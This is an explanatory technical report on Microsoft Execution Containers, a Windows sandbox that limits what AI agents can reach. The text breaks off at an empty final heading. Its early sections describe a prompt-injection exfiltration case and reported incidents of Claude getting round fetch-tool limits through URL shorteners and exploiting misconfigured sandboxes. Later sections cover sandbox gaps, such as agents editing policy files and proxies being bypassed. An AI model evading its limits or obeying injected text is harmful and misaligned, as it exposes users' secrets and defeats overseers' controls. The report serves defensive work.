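# Microsoft Execution Containers for isolating AI agents on Windows PCs

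## What the containers are and what they are for

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) are an open-source software layer for Windows 11 that limits what an AI agent can reach on a PC. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as editing files or running commands. Before the agent starts work, a developer or an IT administrator writes a policy that lists the files, network destinations and desktop functions that the agent, or the code it writes, may use. MXC then runs that code in a container with access to what the policy lists, and Windows blocks everything else. For example, if the policy grants access to only one project folder, the agent can't open the folder with the user's tax returns, whether it tries to do so by mistake or because a stranger tricked it.

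Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check* describes Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) as a policy model plus a software development kit (SDK), a package of code that programmers build into their own products. MXC isn't a separate app, so most people will encounter it inside an agent such as OpenAI's Codex or Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, both of which write and edit software. The developer supplies the policy in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and MXC translates it into controls that the operating system already has (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reporting from the October launch). The technology that enforces the policy in a given run is called the backend. One backend confines a single program, and another moves the agent to a separate Windows account.

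A sandbox is a walled-off place for running code, and containment is the general term for limiting what code can reach. MXC lets programmers choose and configure sandboxes without learning how each one works.

### Why an agent on a PC is a risk

Windows decides most access by account. A program runs under the account of the user who starts it and gets that account's ordinary rights, whether or not it needs them. People have accepted this for decades because a program such as a spreadsheet does roughly what its maker built it to do. An agent started the same way can read every document the user can read, including passwords and access keys that other programs have stored on the disk, and can contact any server on the internet. According to Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, a typical coding agent does run this way, in the user's session, which is the signed-in desktop and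 everything open on it.

It is hard to predict what the agent will do with those rights. The model itself only produces text. Software called a harness sends it a task and a list of tools. The model responds with, for example, a short script, which the harness runs before returning the output to the model. This cycle repeats until the task ends. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), the main difference from traditional software is that agents often use models to generate new, complex code for each prompt, and that code can chain many operations together. An IT department therefore cannot test and approve an agent's scripts in advance, as it can a version of a spreadsheet program.

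Some of those scripts will be wrong, and a wrong script with a user's full rights can overwrite a year of work. Others may carry out someone else's instructions because of prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in a page, file or message and wrongly treats it as instructions. This works because the user's request and the material the agent reads both reach the model as text, and the model has no dependable way to tell which text it should obey and which it should only read.

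The software developer Simon Willison (2026) described a case from July 2026 that shows how an agent can leak private data. Anthropic's chatbot Claude has private memories of a user's past conversations and a tool that fetches web pages. A hostile page can include instructions for the model to add the user's recent answers to the end of a web address and then fetch that address. Whoever runs the server can read the answers in the request. Anthropic had anticipated this and restricted the tool to exact addresses that the user had typed or the companion search tool had returned, but Ayush Paul found a flaw in the design. An agent on a PC could leak far more than memories unless something limits what it can read and where it can send it.

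### An agent that went around a limit

Agents also get past restrictions when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes what Claude did on real websites and servers during tests and in the company's own work. In one group of cases, Claude got around limits in its fetch tool by using URL-shortening services, which issue short web addresses that redirect to longer ones. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, adds that the operator of one shortener, da.gd, contacted Anthropic about it.

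In this case, the limit was built into the agent's own tool, and the agent got around it through the shortener, a public website. If the tool had run in a container with a short list of permitted network destinations, the agent could have reached the shortener only if it was on that list. Such a container would have done little in another case, in which Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. That restriction was on the agency's server, so a container that let the agent visit the site would also have let the query through.

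This is decent evidence that agents work around restrictions, but poor evidence of how often they do so. As Rijo points out, Anthropic investigated its own product and did not publish the number of incidents or the share of test runs in which they occurred. It called the real-world impact minimal and rated these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported on 30 July and 9 September.

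Anthropic's earlier post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August, describes how the company used automated monitors to search transcripts of recent internal tests for models that had broken out. In the tests that ran inside its sandbox tooling, it found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used gaps people left when they misconfigured the sandboxes, though without compromising any outside system. If the same is true on Windows PCs, much of MXC's value will depend on how carefully people write the policies.

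### Microsoft's argument for an outside boundary

Microsoft's launch post of 7 October, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, compresses the case for MXC into one line: "An agent cannot be its own security authority." It illustrates the point with a coding agent that has the job of updating a website. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. An agent needs real access to do useful work. The coding agent must read and change the website's code and run the tools that build and test it. It may also have to read the settings of the live server to learn how the site gets published.
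2. An agent picks its own route to the goal, and a route that makes sense for the task can go beyond what the developer meant to allow. The agent may find that changing the live server's settings is the fastest way to finish, and break the site.
3. If the agent is also the judge of which steps are allowed, the fault that led to a bad step can lead it to approve that step. Microsoft never quite states this premise, but the conclusion needs it.
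4. Therefore someone other than the agent must set the limit, and something that the agent cannot alter must enforce it.

With MXC, the developer would let the agent read and write the code but only read the server settings. The agent does not control this policy, so neither it nor its scripts can widen the permissions. If a script tries to change the settings, the write fails.

Microsoft's argument depends mostly on the claim about self-judgment, which is most convincing for prompt injection. Text that persuades a model to send a file to a stranger will usually also persuade it that sending the file is fine. The claim is weaker for ordinary mistakes, since a model that rereads its own plan catches some of them. A second model could also do the checking. Anthropic's August post described a similar approach using a classifier, a program that sorts actions into suspicious and harmless. It blocks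 attempts to escape a test environment before they run and alerts a human. But the classifier is still outside the agent, so this approach is consistent with Microsoft's conclusion and differs only in the kind of check.

Microsoft makes a good case for having a boundary, but does not show that a developer can specify in advance what an agent will need. This is harder than the website example suggests. Server settings often contain the password for the site's database, so an agent allowed to read them and use the internet can send the password out without breaking any rule. A stricter policy could block network access, but then the agent could not download the software packages that many coding jobs require. The developer therefore has to decide where to draw the boundary for each kind of task.

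### Training, approval and antivirus

Developers already have other ways to keep agents in line, and containment is easy to confuse with them.

Training a model to behave well reduces how often it attempts something harmful, while containment limits the damage an attempt can do. A well-trained model running without a container will still do damage on the rare occasion when its training fails, and a badly trained model in a tight container can still wreck everything the container lets it change. Microsoft says that containment keeps unpredictable behavior from turning into "uncontrollable risk", which is a modest aim because it assumes that some of the behavior will be bad.

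Asking the user for approval works for a few clear questions. It works badly when an agent runs hundreds of commands in an afternoon and each prompt shows a script that the user cannot follow, because people eventually just click yes. A container avoids prompts for actions that its policy already covers, and it can be combined with user approval. According to Millward, agents that use MXC will be able to explain that a missing permission blocks the task, and then look for a safe alternative or, where the software supports it, ask the user or an administrator to act. People would then have to decide only on the exceptions.

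Microsoft's Defender antivirus software scans for known and suspected attacks, and Microsoft says it now covers prompt injection as well. But a scanner has nothing to detect in the edit that breaks the website, because the edit contains no malicious code. It is a valid change to a settings file, made by a legitimate program at its owner's request. A container blocks the edit because the policy does not allow it, whether or not it looks like an attack. Containers also let a hostile action through if the policy permits it, and a scanner may still help in those cases.

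Anthropic's response to its own incidents is an example of combining monitoring with isolation. It built monitoring tools that it says blocked every case in the October report. Rijo reports that Anthropic still switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that the tools catch such behavior reliably.

### Release dates and status

Microsoft introduced the MXC SDK on 2 June 2026 at Build, its annual developer conference, as an early preview that outside programmers can test while the design is still changing. Microsoft said early previews would soon follow for process isolation, which confines a program and anything it starts, and session isolation, which runs the agent under its own Windows account. The command-line version of GitHub Copilot already used process isolation, and OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine, was also running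 on MXC. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) noted that options for very small virtual machines and Linux containers were still planned.

Microsoft made MXC generally available on 7 October. It released version 1.0.0 of the SDK for Rust, .NET and Node.js the same day, according to CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026), which cautions that the descriptions of how MXC enforces its policies are Microsoft's own product claims. By then, the list of agents with MXC support had grown to include Codex and Replit. Support for Manus, Hermes Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code was planned for later. The makers of Manus and Hermes Agent had praised MXC in Microsoft's June announcement.

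MXC moved from preview to finished release in October, when programmers had already known about it for four months. Because the October event drew so much attention, some accounts treat it as MXC's first appearance. One is DoNews' *微软发布MXC SDK强化Windows AI智能体安全执行能力* (2026), a Chinese newsflash labelled as AI-generated. It reports that Microsoft launched the SDK on 8 October and that the technical details and release date were still unpublished, although version 1.0.0 was already out.

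Integration with Agent 365, Microsoft's service for overseeing agents, did not arrive with it. *Build 2026*, a summary of the June announcements, gave July as the date for this integration, but in October Microsoft was still promising to bring Agent 365's controls to agents on the PC "soon". The last column of the table gives each part's status when it was announced, in either June or October 2026. Any of these entries may have changed since, especially those from June.

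| Part | Status | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| MXC on Windows 11 | Available | October 2026 (Millward) |
| SDK 1.0.0 for Rust, .NET and Node.js | Available | October 2026 (CodeReport Global) |
| Process isolation | Available | October 2026 (Millward) |
| Session isolation | Experimental: early preview, at first without an interactive desktop | June 2026 (Microsoft) |
| Small virtual machines (micro-VMs) | Promised, no date | June 2026 (Microsoft) |
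| Linux containers on Windows | Promised, no date | June 2026 (Microsoft) |
| MXC in Windows 365 for Agents, which runs agents on cloud PCs | Promised, no date | June 2026 (Microsoft) |
| Policies through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service | Promised "soon" | October 2026 (Millward) |
| Agent 365 controls for agents on the PC | Promised "soon" | October 2026 (*Microsoft Execution Containers*) |
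| Telling agent activity from user activity through Entra, Microsoft's identity service | Promised "soon" | October 2026 (*Microsoft Execution Containers*) |

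## The policy that says what an agent may read, change and connect to

To run a command in a container, a program sends MXC a request containing the command and a policy for that run only. The policy covers files, the network, the desktop and time. If the developer leaves out part of the policy, MXC uses a default, and nearly all the defaults deny access.

### What a policy can contain

The policy controls access to files through three lists of paths, which are the addresses of files or folders on the disk. `readonlyPaths` lists what the code may read, `readwritePaths` what it may also change, and `deniedPaths` what it may not access. Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, examined the source code of the June preview and found that these names are slightly misleading. Read-only access also lets the code run programs in a folder, which a coding agent needs in order to use a compiler or a testing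 tool. Read-write access includes deleting, so an agent that is allowed to edit a project can also delete everything in it.

The developer sets a default for outgoing network connections, allow or deny, and can add exceptions. According to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of personal notes on the October release, the rules can refer to host names (such as github.com), numeric addresses, ports or protocols, though some backends can't enforce them. The developer can also send the traffic through a proxy, an intermediary program that makes the connections and applies its own rules. Varlock, a tool that manages access keys and other secrets, used a proxy in July, when MXC did not yet enforce host lists on Windows. Its proxy gave the secrets only to hosts the developer had declared.

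The desktop rules cover opening windows, using the clipboard and injecting input, which means sending fake keystrokes and mouse clicks to other programs. A script that can type into a command window outside the container can use it to run commands the policy forbids. The clipboard matters because it often holds a password the user has just copied. Holmwood also found restrictions on smaller things, such as changing the display settings or logging the user off.

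*MXC(Microsoft Execution Containers)* (2026), a Chinese-language blog post about the preview, goes through the defaults field by field:

| Part of the policy | Default in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Read-only, read-write and denied paths | Empty lists |
| Outgoing connections | Blocked |
| Opening windows | Not allowed |
| Clipboard | No access |
| Input injection | Not allowed |
| Time limit | 0, which means no limit |

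Time is the odd one out. A script stuck in a loop will run until somebody notices, unless the developer sets a limit.

According to the same post, the format blocks nothing by itself, and in the preview some lines had no effect and produced no error. Microsoft listed denied paths among the features that did not yet work on Windows. A developer could therefore give an agent access to a project folder, deny it one subfolder, and get no protection for that subfolder. Windows now enforces denied paths, according to the October release notes. CodeReport Global still advises developers to confirm which file and network rules take effect on their chosen backend.

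### Microsoft's website example, request by request

A policy for Microsoft's website example could look as follows, with the site's code in a folder called a repository.

```
filesystem: {
  readwritePaths: ['C:\\work\\website'],
  readonlyPaths: ['C:\\deploy\\server-config',
                  'C:\\Program Files\\nodejs']
},
network: {
  egress: { default: 'deny' }
  // plus rules that allow github.com and registry.npmjs.org
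},
timeoutMs: 1800000
```

Most of the field names follow a working example for version 1.0 that CodeReport Global published, but `readwritePaths` comes from the June format. "Egress" means outgoing traffic. The line that starts with two slashes is a comment that replaces the rules naming two hosts, one for shared code and one for software packages. The second read-only folder contains Node.js, the program that builds and tests this site. The time limit is half an hour, given in milliseconds.

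Here is what happens to five requests under this policy:

1. **Edit the repository.** The agent's script opens `C:\work\website\index.html` for writing. The file is inside a read-write folder, so Windows lets the change through.
2. **Read the server settings.** The script opens a file in `C:\deploy\server-config` for reading. The read-only list covers the folder, and the script gets the contents.
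3. **Change the server settings.** The script opens the same file again, this time for writing. A program has to tell Windows which kind of access it wants when it opens a file, and this folder is open only for reading. Windows returns an "access denied" error and the file stays as it was.
4. **Read a private key.** Developers often keep the key that logs them in to their servers in a folder called `.ssh` inside their home folder. No list in the policy includes that folder, so the request fails without any rule that mentions keys.
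5. **Contact an unlisted host.** The script tries to upload a file to files.example.net. No exception covers that host, the default is to deny, and the connection fails.

The fourth request shows why the defaults matter, since a developer who tried to list every secret on the disk would surely forget some. Secrets can also be in environment variables, the settings a program passes to the programs it starts. Holmwood found that the preview gave contained code a fresh set of these variables, so the code did not inherit keys from the parent program.

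After the third request fails, the agent can still copy the settings file into the repository and edit the copy, because the policy lets it read the settings folder and write to the repository. This is usually harmless. But if the publishing process takes server settings from the repository, the change reaches the live site even though every step was within the policy.

Microsoft also doesn't say where the server settings are. The policy above assumes that they are files on the PC, but many sites keep them with a hosting company, and an agent reads them by sending the company's server a request with an access key. MXC can then allow or block the connection, but the hosting company's server controls whether the key permits changes. CodeReport Global makes the general point that a sandbox can't control what a signed-in account may do on a remote service. To let the agent read the settings but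 not change them, the developer would need a read-only key.

Microsoft's cloud offers finer control over network access. Its *Control egress* documentation for Azure sandboxes shows rules that match a particular web address and type of request. An administrator could use them to allow only GET requests, which normally fetch data without changing anything.

### When two rules overlap

If the server settings are in a subfolder of the repository, as in many projects, both the read-write rule and the read-only rule cover them. The developer presumably expects the stricter rule to take precedence.

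Marking a settings subfolder as read-only might not protect it if the agent can write to the repository that contains it. On some versions of Windows, according to Holmwood, MXC enforces file rules by adding entries for the container to Windows's permission lists for files and folders. Windows combines the "allow" entries that apply to a file, so the subfolder would still inherit write access from the repository, and the agent could change the settings. Newer versions of Windows take the policy's read-only and read-write lists directly and may treat the overlap differently, so a developer has to test it. It is simpler to keep the settings outside any folder that the agent can write to.

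Denied paths are the proper way to exclude part of a larger grant, and they work only if they override that grant. On PCs without the newer mechanism, MXC does this by putting temporary "deny" entries on the files themselves, according to the October notes. Windows reads a deny entry before an allow entry set at the same level. Denying the subfolder would stop the agent from changing the settings in it, but also from reading them, which the job requires.

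The reverse case, allowing a folder inside a denied one, is risky because the result may depend on the PC's backend. Under the ordinary Windows rules, an allow entry set directly on a folder overrides a deny entry it inherits. A developer who denies the home folder but allows one project in it may get the intended result on one PC and a different result on another.

Azure avoids this kind of problem by checking its network rules in order. It applies the first rule that matches a request and ignores the rest. But reordering the rules can change the result, and anyone who writes policies for both products has to remember which system each one uses.

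### Keeping the policy out of the agent's reach

*Microsoft Execution Containers* requires the policy to stay outside the agent's control. The program that calls the SDK therefore holds the policy and sends it to MXC with the command. The restrictions take effect before the contained code starts running. A script inside the container cannot change the policy to gain more access, because the program that holds it is outside the container.

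A careless developer can undo this by storing the policy where the agent can edit it. MXC can also take its request from a JSON file, and the obvious place for that file is the project's repository, where colleagues can share it and see its history. Teams already do this with other agents, and Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, part of the manual for its coding agent Claude Code, suggests storing permission settings alongside the code for this reason. But the agent in the website example can write to the whole repository. Editing the policy file won't loosen the current run, since MXC has already read the file, but it can loosen the next one. An agent might do this without bad intentions, just to fix an "access denied" error. The policy file therefore belongs outside the writable folders or on the denied list.

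### Finding out what to allow

The policy for the website was easy to write because the job was simple. Real development tools read and write in dozens of places their users don't know about, and if a policy leaves one out, a build can fail with an unhelpful error.

The SDK can fill in part of the list, and Microsoft's sample code from June uses two helper functions to do this. `getAvailableToolsPolicy` takes the PC's environment variables, which include the folders where Windows looks for programs, and returns paths for the read-only list. `getTemporaryFilesPolicy` returns folders for temporary files, which go on the read-write list. The sample then blocks the network and sets a 30-second time limit.

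Microsoft warned at the time that policies generated by the SDK were "overly permissive" in some known cases, and said it would deal with this before a wider release. It removed the warning on 6 October, the day before version 1.0 came out. The removal is weak evidence that the generated lists are now short. A developer can check this on a given PC by printing and reading the lists.

With audit mode, added in the October release, a developer runs a trusted program once with the option `--audit`, and MXC records what the program accesses and writes a policy from the record. To capture everything the program tries to access, MXC switches the sandbox off for that run. Microsoft tells developers never to use the mode on untrusted code. For trusted tools, it saves a lot of work. The October notes cite a developer on the forum Hacker News who said that it replaces the repeated rounds of tracing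 usually needed to get a new harness running in a Linux sandbox.

The resulting policy still needs editing because it is based on a single run. If all the tests passed in that run, the policy won't include the folder where the testing tool saves its failure reports. The policy may also include too much. If a tool opens a file of saved passwords when it starts, the policy will include that file even if the job doesn't need it.

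Audit mode can't help with the scripts an agent writes, because a developer can't record in advance what a future script will access. A newly generated script is also the kind of code that Microsoft says must never run in this mode. A developer can, however, audit the parts of the agent's setup that stay the same. For the website, that would mean building and testing the site by hand in audit mode, trimming the resulting policy, and then giving it to the agent.

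Some jobs will still need permissions that developers don't expect. Crabbox, a tool that runs commands in sandboxes, gives instructions for running a project's tests through MXC with npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript. The tests only print text, but the command needs permission to use the Windows desktop because npm on Windows starts through a small script, Crabbox runs that script in PowerShell, and PowerShell requires the permission. The sample command also turns on all network access, the kind of shortcut people take when they can't tell which hosts a job will contact.

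### Permission prompts and file permissions

A phone handles the same problem by giving an app no access to the camera at first, then asking the user for permission when the app tries to use it. Nobody has to predict what the app will need, and the user can see what they were doing when the request appeared.

Depending on the type of tool, Claude Code's manual mode asks the user before an action runs. The user can answer yes, no, or yes and don't ask again. Each time they choose the last option, they add a line to a policy, usually in a hurry to get back to work. Anthropic also offers an automatic mode in which a classifier, instead of the user, reviews the actions.

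Permission prompts work better for phone apps than for agents, though. Anyone can decide whether an app may use the camera, and the app needs to ask only once. An agent's requests are harder to judge and far more frequent. With MXC, a developer or administrator decides once, in advance and with time to think, and the user may never see the decision. (Companies can also set limits centrally, as Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* describes.) The drawback is that the developer or administrator has to guess what the task will require. Microsoft says that human confirmation can stay in place for sensitive actions. A sensible division would be to let the policy cover routine file operations and leave the user to decide matters such as whether to publish the site.

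An MXC policy applies to one run of an agent, so a user can start two agents with different access to the same folder, and that access ends when the run does. Ordinary Windows file permissions instead specify what each account may do with a file, whichever program the user runs. The MXC policy also covers the network and the clipboard, which file permissions don't.

With process isolation, the policy can give an agent less access than the user has, but never more. If a developer puts a colleague's private folder on the read-write list, the agent still can't open it, because Windows also checks the user's own rights. An administrator could get some of the same effect without MXC by creating a second account for the agent and giving it access to folders one by one. Session isolation does something similar automatically.

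### A task whose needs nobody knows in advance

Suppose the developer now asks the agent why the website's checkout page fails for some customers. The answer could be in the code, in a log file in another folder, in the database, or in a change that the payment company announced on its site last week.

Under the policy for the website, the agent reads the code, finds no explanation there, tries the log folder and gets an error. If it stops and reports which folder it needs, the developer loses a few minutes. It would be worse if the agent settled for a plausible explanation based on the files it could read, and the developer believed it.

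To avoid that, the developer could give the agent access to the whole home folder and the whole internet. The agent would then probably find the fault, but it could also read the private key and contact the unlisted host. Those two permissions are all it needs to leak the key if it follows a hostile instruction in a log file or on a web page.

A developer can compromise between a narrow policy and a broad one in several ways. One is to start narrow and add a folder each time the agent runs into a limit, which works if the runs are short and someone is at the keyboard. Another is to split the job into two runs, where the first can read widely but has no network access, and the second has network access but can read only the project. However, if the first run can write to the project folder, it can leave a copy of the key there for the second run to send, so somebody would have to check the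 folder between runs.

Write access is the easiest permission to grant broadly. CodeReport Global recommends giving the agent a disposable copy of the project, which the developer can replace if the agent ruins it. But an agent that can both read a key and connect to the network could send the key off the PC, and the developer couldn't get it back. When a task's needs are unclear, it makes sense to let the agent write freely to a copy but strictly limit which secrets it can read and which hosts it can reach.

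Other sandboxes let people change some of the rules partway through. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* labels every policy field as either static, meaning it locks when the sandbox starts, or dynamic, meaning an operator can change it while the sandbox is running. The rules about folders are static. In the Hacker News discussion that the October notes summarize, one developer wanted to go further, with a sandbox that starts with minimal access and collects blocked requests on a dashboard, where the user can grant them later while the agent continues with other work. Commenters pointed to two existing projects, nono.sh and OpenShell, as partial solutions.

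## How process isolation confines a single program

MXC on Windows enforces a policy with a process container unless a developer picks another backend. The contained program and anything it starts run in the user's own session, on the same Windows kernel (the core of the operating system) as everything else on the PC. But when one of them tries to open a file, make a connection or read the clipboard, Windows checks the request against a much shorter list of rights than the user has.

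Holmwood published the fullest public account of how this works, a reading of the source code, two days after Microsoft showed the preview. It explains how Microsoft built the isolation but doesn't test whether it works. Microsoft has also changed the code heavily since. A commenter cited in the October notes, *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, found more changed lines in one month of MXC than in two or three years of runc, a standard program for running Linux containers. The notes still describe the default Windows backend as based on AppContainer, so the overall design has survived, but small details of the sequence Holmwood described in June may be out of date.

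### The container's identity

Windows identifies every account by a unique label called a security identifier (SID). Each entry in a file's permission list applies to one SID, and an ordinary program runs with the SID of the user's account.

AppContainer is a long-standing Windows sandbox that Microsoft first built for apps from its store. It gives a program a second SID, which belongs to the container. The agent from the website example could run in a container named `website-agent`. MXC has Windows create a profile under that name, and Windows computes the SID from the name. When a script in the container opens a file, Windows checks that both the user and the container have access. The user is allowed to open the tax returns, but the files' permission lists have no entry that covers the container, so the script's request fails.

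To give one container access to a file, a programmer adds the container's SID to the file's permission list, as Microsoft's *Implementing an AppContainer* explains. The broadest group SID, ALL APPLICATION PACKAGES, covers every AppContainer on the PC. Windows grants this group access to much of its system folder because programs need the shared code stored there to start. A container can therefore read many files that no policy lists, though most of them are the same on every PC and reveal nothing private.

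### From the request to a running program

In the June code, MXC starts a contained program like this:

1. MXC creates the AppContainer profile. If one with that name already exists, it works out the same SID from the name.
2. It lists the capabilities, which are named rights to a class of resources. `internetClient`, for example, allows outgoing connections. MXC takes the capabilities that the developer asked for, always adds one called `AgenticAppContainer`, and normally adds `internetClient` if the policy allows network access by default.
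3. If the developer has chosen least-privilege mode, MXC takes the program out of ALL APPLICATION PACKAGES and puts it in a smaller group that can reach less.
4. If the policy forbids windows, MXC has Windows refuse the program all access to win32k.sys, the part of the kernel that draws windows and handles the keyboard and mouse. Attackers have found many flaws in win32k.sys over the years, and a flaw in the kernel can hand a program the whole PC.
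5. Windows creates the program in a suspended state, with a fresh set of environment variables. The program is in memory but has not run a single instruction.
6. MXC creates a Job Object, a Windows feature that applies limits to a group of programs, and puts the suspended program in it. These limits cover the clipboard, the display settings, switching between desktops, logging off, and objects such as windows that belong to other programs.
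7. MXC resumes the program.

MXC starts the program suspended so that it can attach the limits before any of the program's code runs. Otherwise, a script could run for a few milliseconds without them, which is long enough to copy a password from the clipboard. The win32k block doesn't have this problem because Windows applies it while creating the program.

That block is all or nothing, and Microsoft intends it for background work that needs no screen. Some command-line tools still depend on win32k, which is probably why PowerShell needed the desktop permission to run in Crabbox's instructions for npm.

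When a policy allows windows, the Job Object can still restrict individual desktop actions, so a program may be able to show a window but not read the clipboard. Two of the limits, on fake keystrokes and on changing the input method, exist only in newer versions of Windows. Holmwood found that on older versions, MXC leaves these two out so that Windows doesn't reject the whole set, and the run goes ahead without them. Integrity levels provide a second defense against fake keystrokes. Windows gives every AppContainer program a low integrity level, a rank that it uses alongside permission lists, and a low-ranked program can't send input to higher-ranked ones, which include most of the user's programs. Microsoft's code includes a test program that runs inside a container and tries the forbidden desktop actions to confirm that they fail.

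The fresh environment in step 5 can still contain access keys. It leaves out the parent program's variables, as Holmwood says, but Windows builds it partly from the variables it has saved for the user, and developers do save access keys there. *MXC(Microsoft Execution Containers)* describes a test in June in which a marker value saved in the user's settings appeared in the output of a contained command that prints all variables.

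The author also found a worse case in the code for BaseContainer, the newer way to build the sandbox. Some Windows builds did not accept a list of environment variables, and MXC then tried again without one. According to Microsoft's reference page *Create Process in Sandbox*, a program started without a list inherits the variables of the program that started it. The agent's script could then receive a key stored in the harness's own variables. Developers can repeat the test on any version by running `set` inside a container and reading the output.

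### Three ways to enforce the file rules

MXC has three ways to apply the policy's lists of folders, and which one it uses depends on the PC.

The crudest method is to add entries for the container's SID to the permission lists of the folders listed in the policy. These entries are on the user's real folders and remain after the program ends unless something removes them.

According to Holmwood, MXC keeps a record on disk of every entry it adds and reverses each one when the run ends. It also does this if its own code fails or the user stops it with Ctrl-C. If it stops too suddenly to clean up, it looks for leftover records the next time it starts and cleans up then. Holmwood calls this a lot of machinery for a fallback, which is fair, and it can still leave entries behind. According to *MXC(Microsoft Execution Containers)*, if an entry can't be removed at the end of a run, the code ignores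 the error and relies on the next start to retry. The post suggests a small separate watchdog program that would clean up whenever the main one stops.

The second way doesn't change the permission lists. A Windows component holds a separate list of paths for each container and controls the container's access to files as it runs. Microsoft calls this component the Bound File System (BFS), though Holmwood expands BFS as Brokered File System. MXC uses the Windows tool `bfscfg.exe` to register each folder under the container's name, and a single command at the end clears everything registered under that name. Holmwood's statement that there is nothing to undo is true only of the folders themselves, because the registrations are also stored on the PC. If clearing them fails, the run still doesn't count as failed.

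BaseContainer is the newest of the three. MXC writes the folders, capabilities, desktop limits and win32k setting into one specification and passes it to Windows in a single function call. Windows then builds the whole sandbox, so the operating system handles most of the start-up steps instead of MXC's code. Holmwood assumed that Windows turns the folder lists into entries on permission lists, but Microsoft's reference says that Windows uses BFS. If so, BaseContainer also leaves the permission lists on the user's folders unchanged.

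The reference contains several more details that matter to anyone writing a policy:

- A folder grant covers all its subfolders, but there is an exception for a whole drive. If a developer puts `C:\` on the read-write list, the program gets only the top folder. Microsoft gives no such exception for the read-only list.
- If Windows can't identify a capability that the developer asked for, it refuses to start the program. It also returns an error if the specification lists folders or a proxy but leaves AppContainer switched off. A typing mistake therefore leads to a failed run, which is easier to notice than a weak sandbox.
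- A program inside an AppContainer can't call the function. An agent that is itself contained this way can't use BaseContainer to put its scripts into a tighter container.

### Which way a particular PC uses

MXC tries BaseContainer first, then BFS, then entries on the permission lists. In June, Microsoft's standard build left out BFS, so on a PC without BaseContainer, MXC went straight to changing permission lists.

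It was hard to tell in advance which PCs could run BaseContainer. Crabbox found that MXC 0.6.1 reported it as available on Microsoft's standard Azure images of Windows 11, versions 24H2 and 25H2, but runs then failed because Windows had the feature switched off. A preview of Windows Server, build 29595, had neither BaseContainer nor BFS, so MXC fell back to permission entries. *MXC(Microsoft Execution Containers)* describes another PC that reported BaseContainer, where MXC did run with an older version of the policy format, using the older AppContainer method. Crabbox's setup check therefore starts a harmless sandbox to see whether it works, which is good practice for anyone who needs to know what a PC supports.

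Two PCs in an IT department can therefore receive the same policy and enforce it differently. In June the policy format had a setting, `allowDaclMutation`, that controlled whether MXC could change permission lists, which Windows calls DACLs. The setting was on by default. With it off, the run failed on any PC that had no better way to enforce the policy, so an administrator would at least find out which PCs those were.

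### Tying network rules to one container

The simplest network rule is the `internetClient` capability, which a contained program needs to connect to the internet. It allows connections to any server, but the agent in the website example should reach only GitHub and the npm registry, so it needs a more selective rule.

Windows Firewall can filter traffic by destination, but its rules usually apply to a program or to the whole PC, so they could also restrict the user's own work. For example, the agent's scripts run in Node.js, and a rule for Node.js would also affect any Node.js programs the user runs outside the container. MXC's code therefore writes the container's SID into each firewall rule, so that Windows applies the rule only to traffic from that container.

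As of June, Microsoft had written the firewall code that Holmwood described but had not yet opened it to users. *MXC(Microsoft Execution Containers)* found that MXC on Windows rejected any request with a list of hosts before starting the program, and told the developer to remove the list.

MXC's error message suggested using a proxy instead. According to Microsoft's function reference, all outgoing traffic flows through the proxy, but MXC printed a warning that only programs using WinHTTP, a Windows component for web requests, would go through it and that others might bypass it. The warning seems more accurate, because in Microsoft's notes on individual tools, the download program curl went through the proxy with the older AppContainer method but not with BaseContainer. PowerShell's web command failed with both because it couldn't look up the server's address.

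A proxy on Windows was therefore useful for logging but could not be the only barrier. With the older method, MXC also needed an administrator's approval to set up the proxy and refused to start the program without it. This is the safe way to fail, but *MXC(Microsoft Execution Containers)* raises the concern that a busy administrator would delete the proxy line to get rid of the error. Varlock's use of a proxy is more secure than most because a program that bypasses the proxy doesn't get the secrets.

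Holmwood distinguishes limits that the kernel enforces from limits that need the program's cooperation. The first group includes the container's SID, the win32k block and the desktop limits, and the second included the proxy.

### What had changed by October

Microsoft's June introduction to the code, also titled *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, provides a baseline for comparison with the October notes.

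| On Windows | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum version | Windows 11 24H2, build 26100 | Windows 11 24H2 |
| Denied paths | Rejected with BaseContainer, enforced with permission entries | Enforced with both |
| Rules for particular hosts | Rejected | Probably enforced |
| Proxy | Reliable only for programs that use WinHTTP | No change reported for Windows |
| BaseContainer function | Experimental | Still has "Experimental" in its name |
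| SDK | Starts a separate MXC program | Runs inside the developer's program |

Denied paths are the clearest improvement. In the June code, a denied path stopped the run with an error on PCs that used BaseContainer, while on PCs that used permission entries, MXC accepted the same policy and blocked the path. The specification that MXC passed to Windows in June had no field for denied paths. The October notes describe BaseContainer PCs as enforcing them natively, so Microsoft must have found another way to pass them to Windows by then.

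The evidence that MXC now filters connections by host on Windows is indirect. According to the notes, Simon Willison complained that MXC on macOS rejects rules based on host name, IP address, port or protocol, and macOS enforces the least of the three systems. The notes mention no such gap on Windows, which suggests that host filtering works there. A developer who relies on it should allow one host and check that a connection to another fails.

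BaseContainer is part of a finished product, but the Windows function that MXC calls was still experimental in June, and Microsoft warned that it could change. Holmwood noticed that Microsoft had published the function's documentation on 26 May and took this as a strong sign that it was heading for general release. On 9 October a commenter on Hacker News was still calling it `Experimental_CreateProcessInSandbox`. Microsoft has promised to keep version 1 of the SDK compatible from one update to the next, but it has made no such promise to developers who call the Windows function directly.

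The change to the SDK may affect cleanup. In June the SDK started a separate program, which created the container and cleaned up after it. Now the same work can happen inside the harness. If the harness crashes, the cleanup code presumably stops with it, and any leftover entries are not removed until the next start. Developers can still run the separate program.

### What one run can leave for the next

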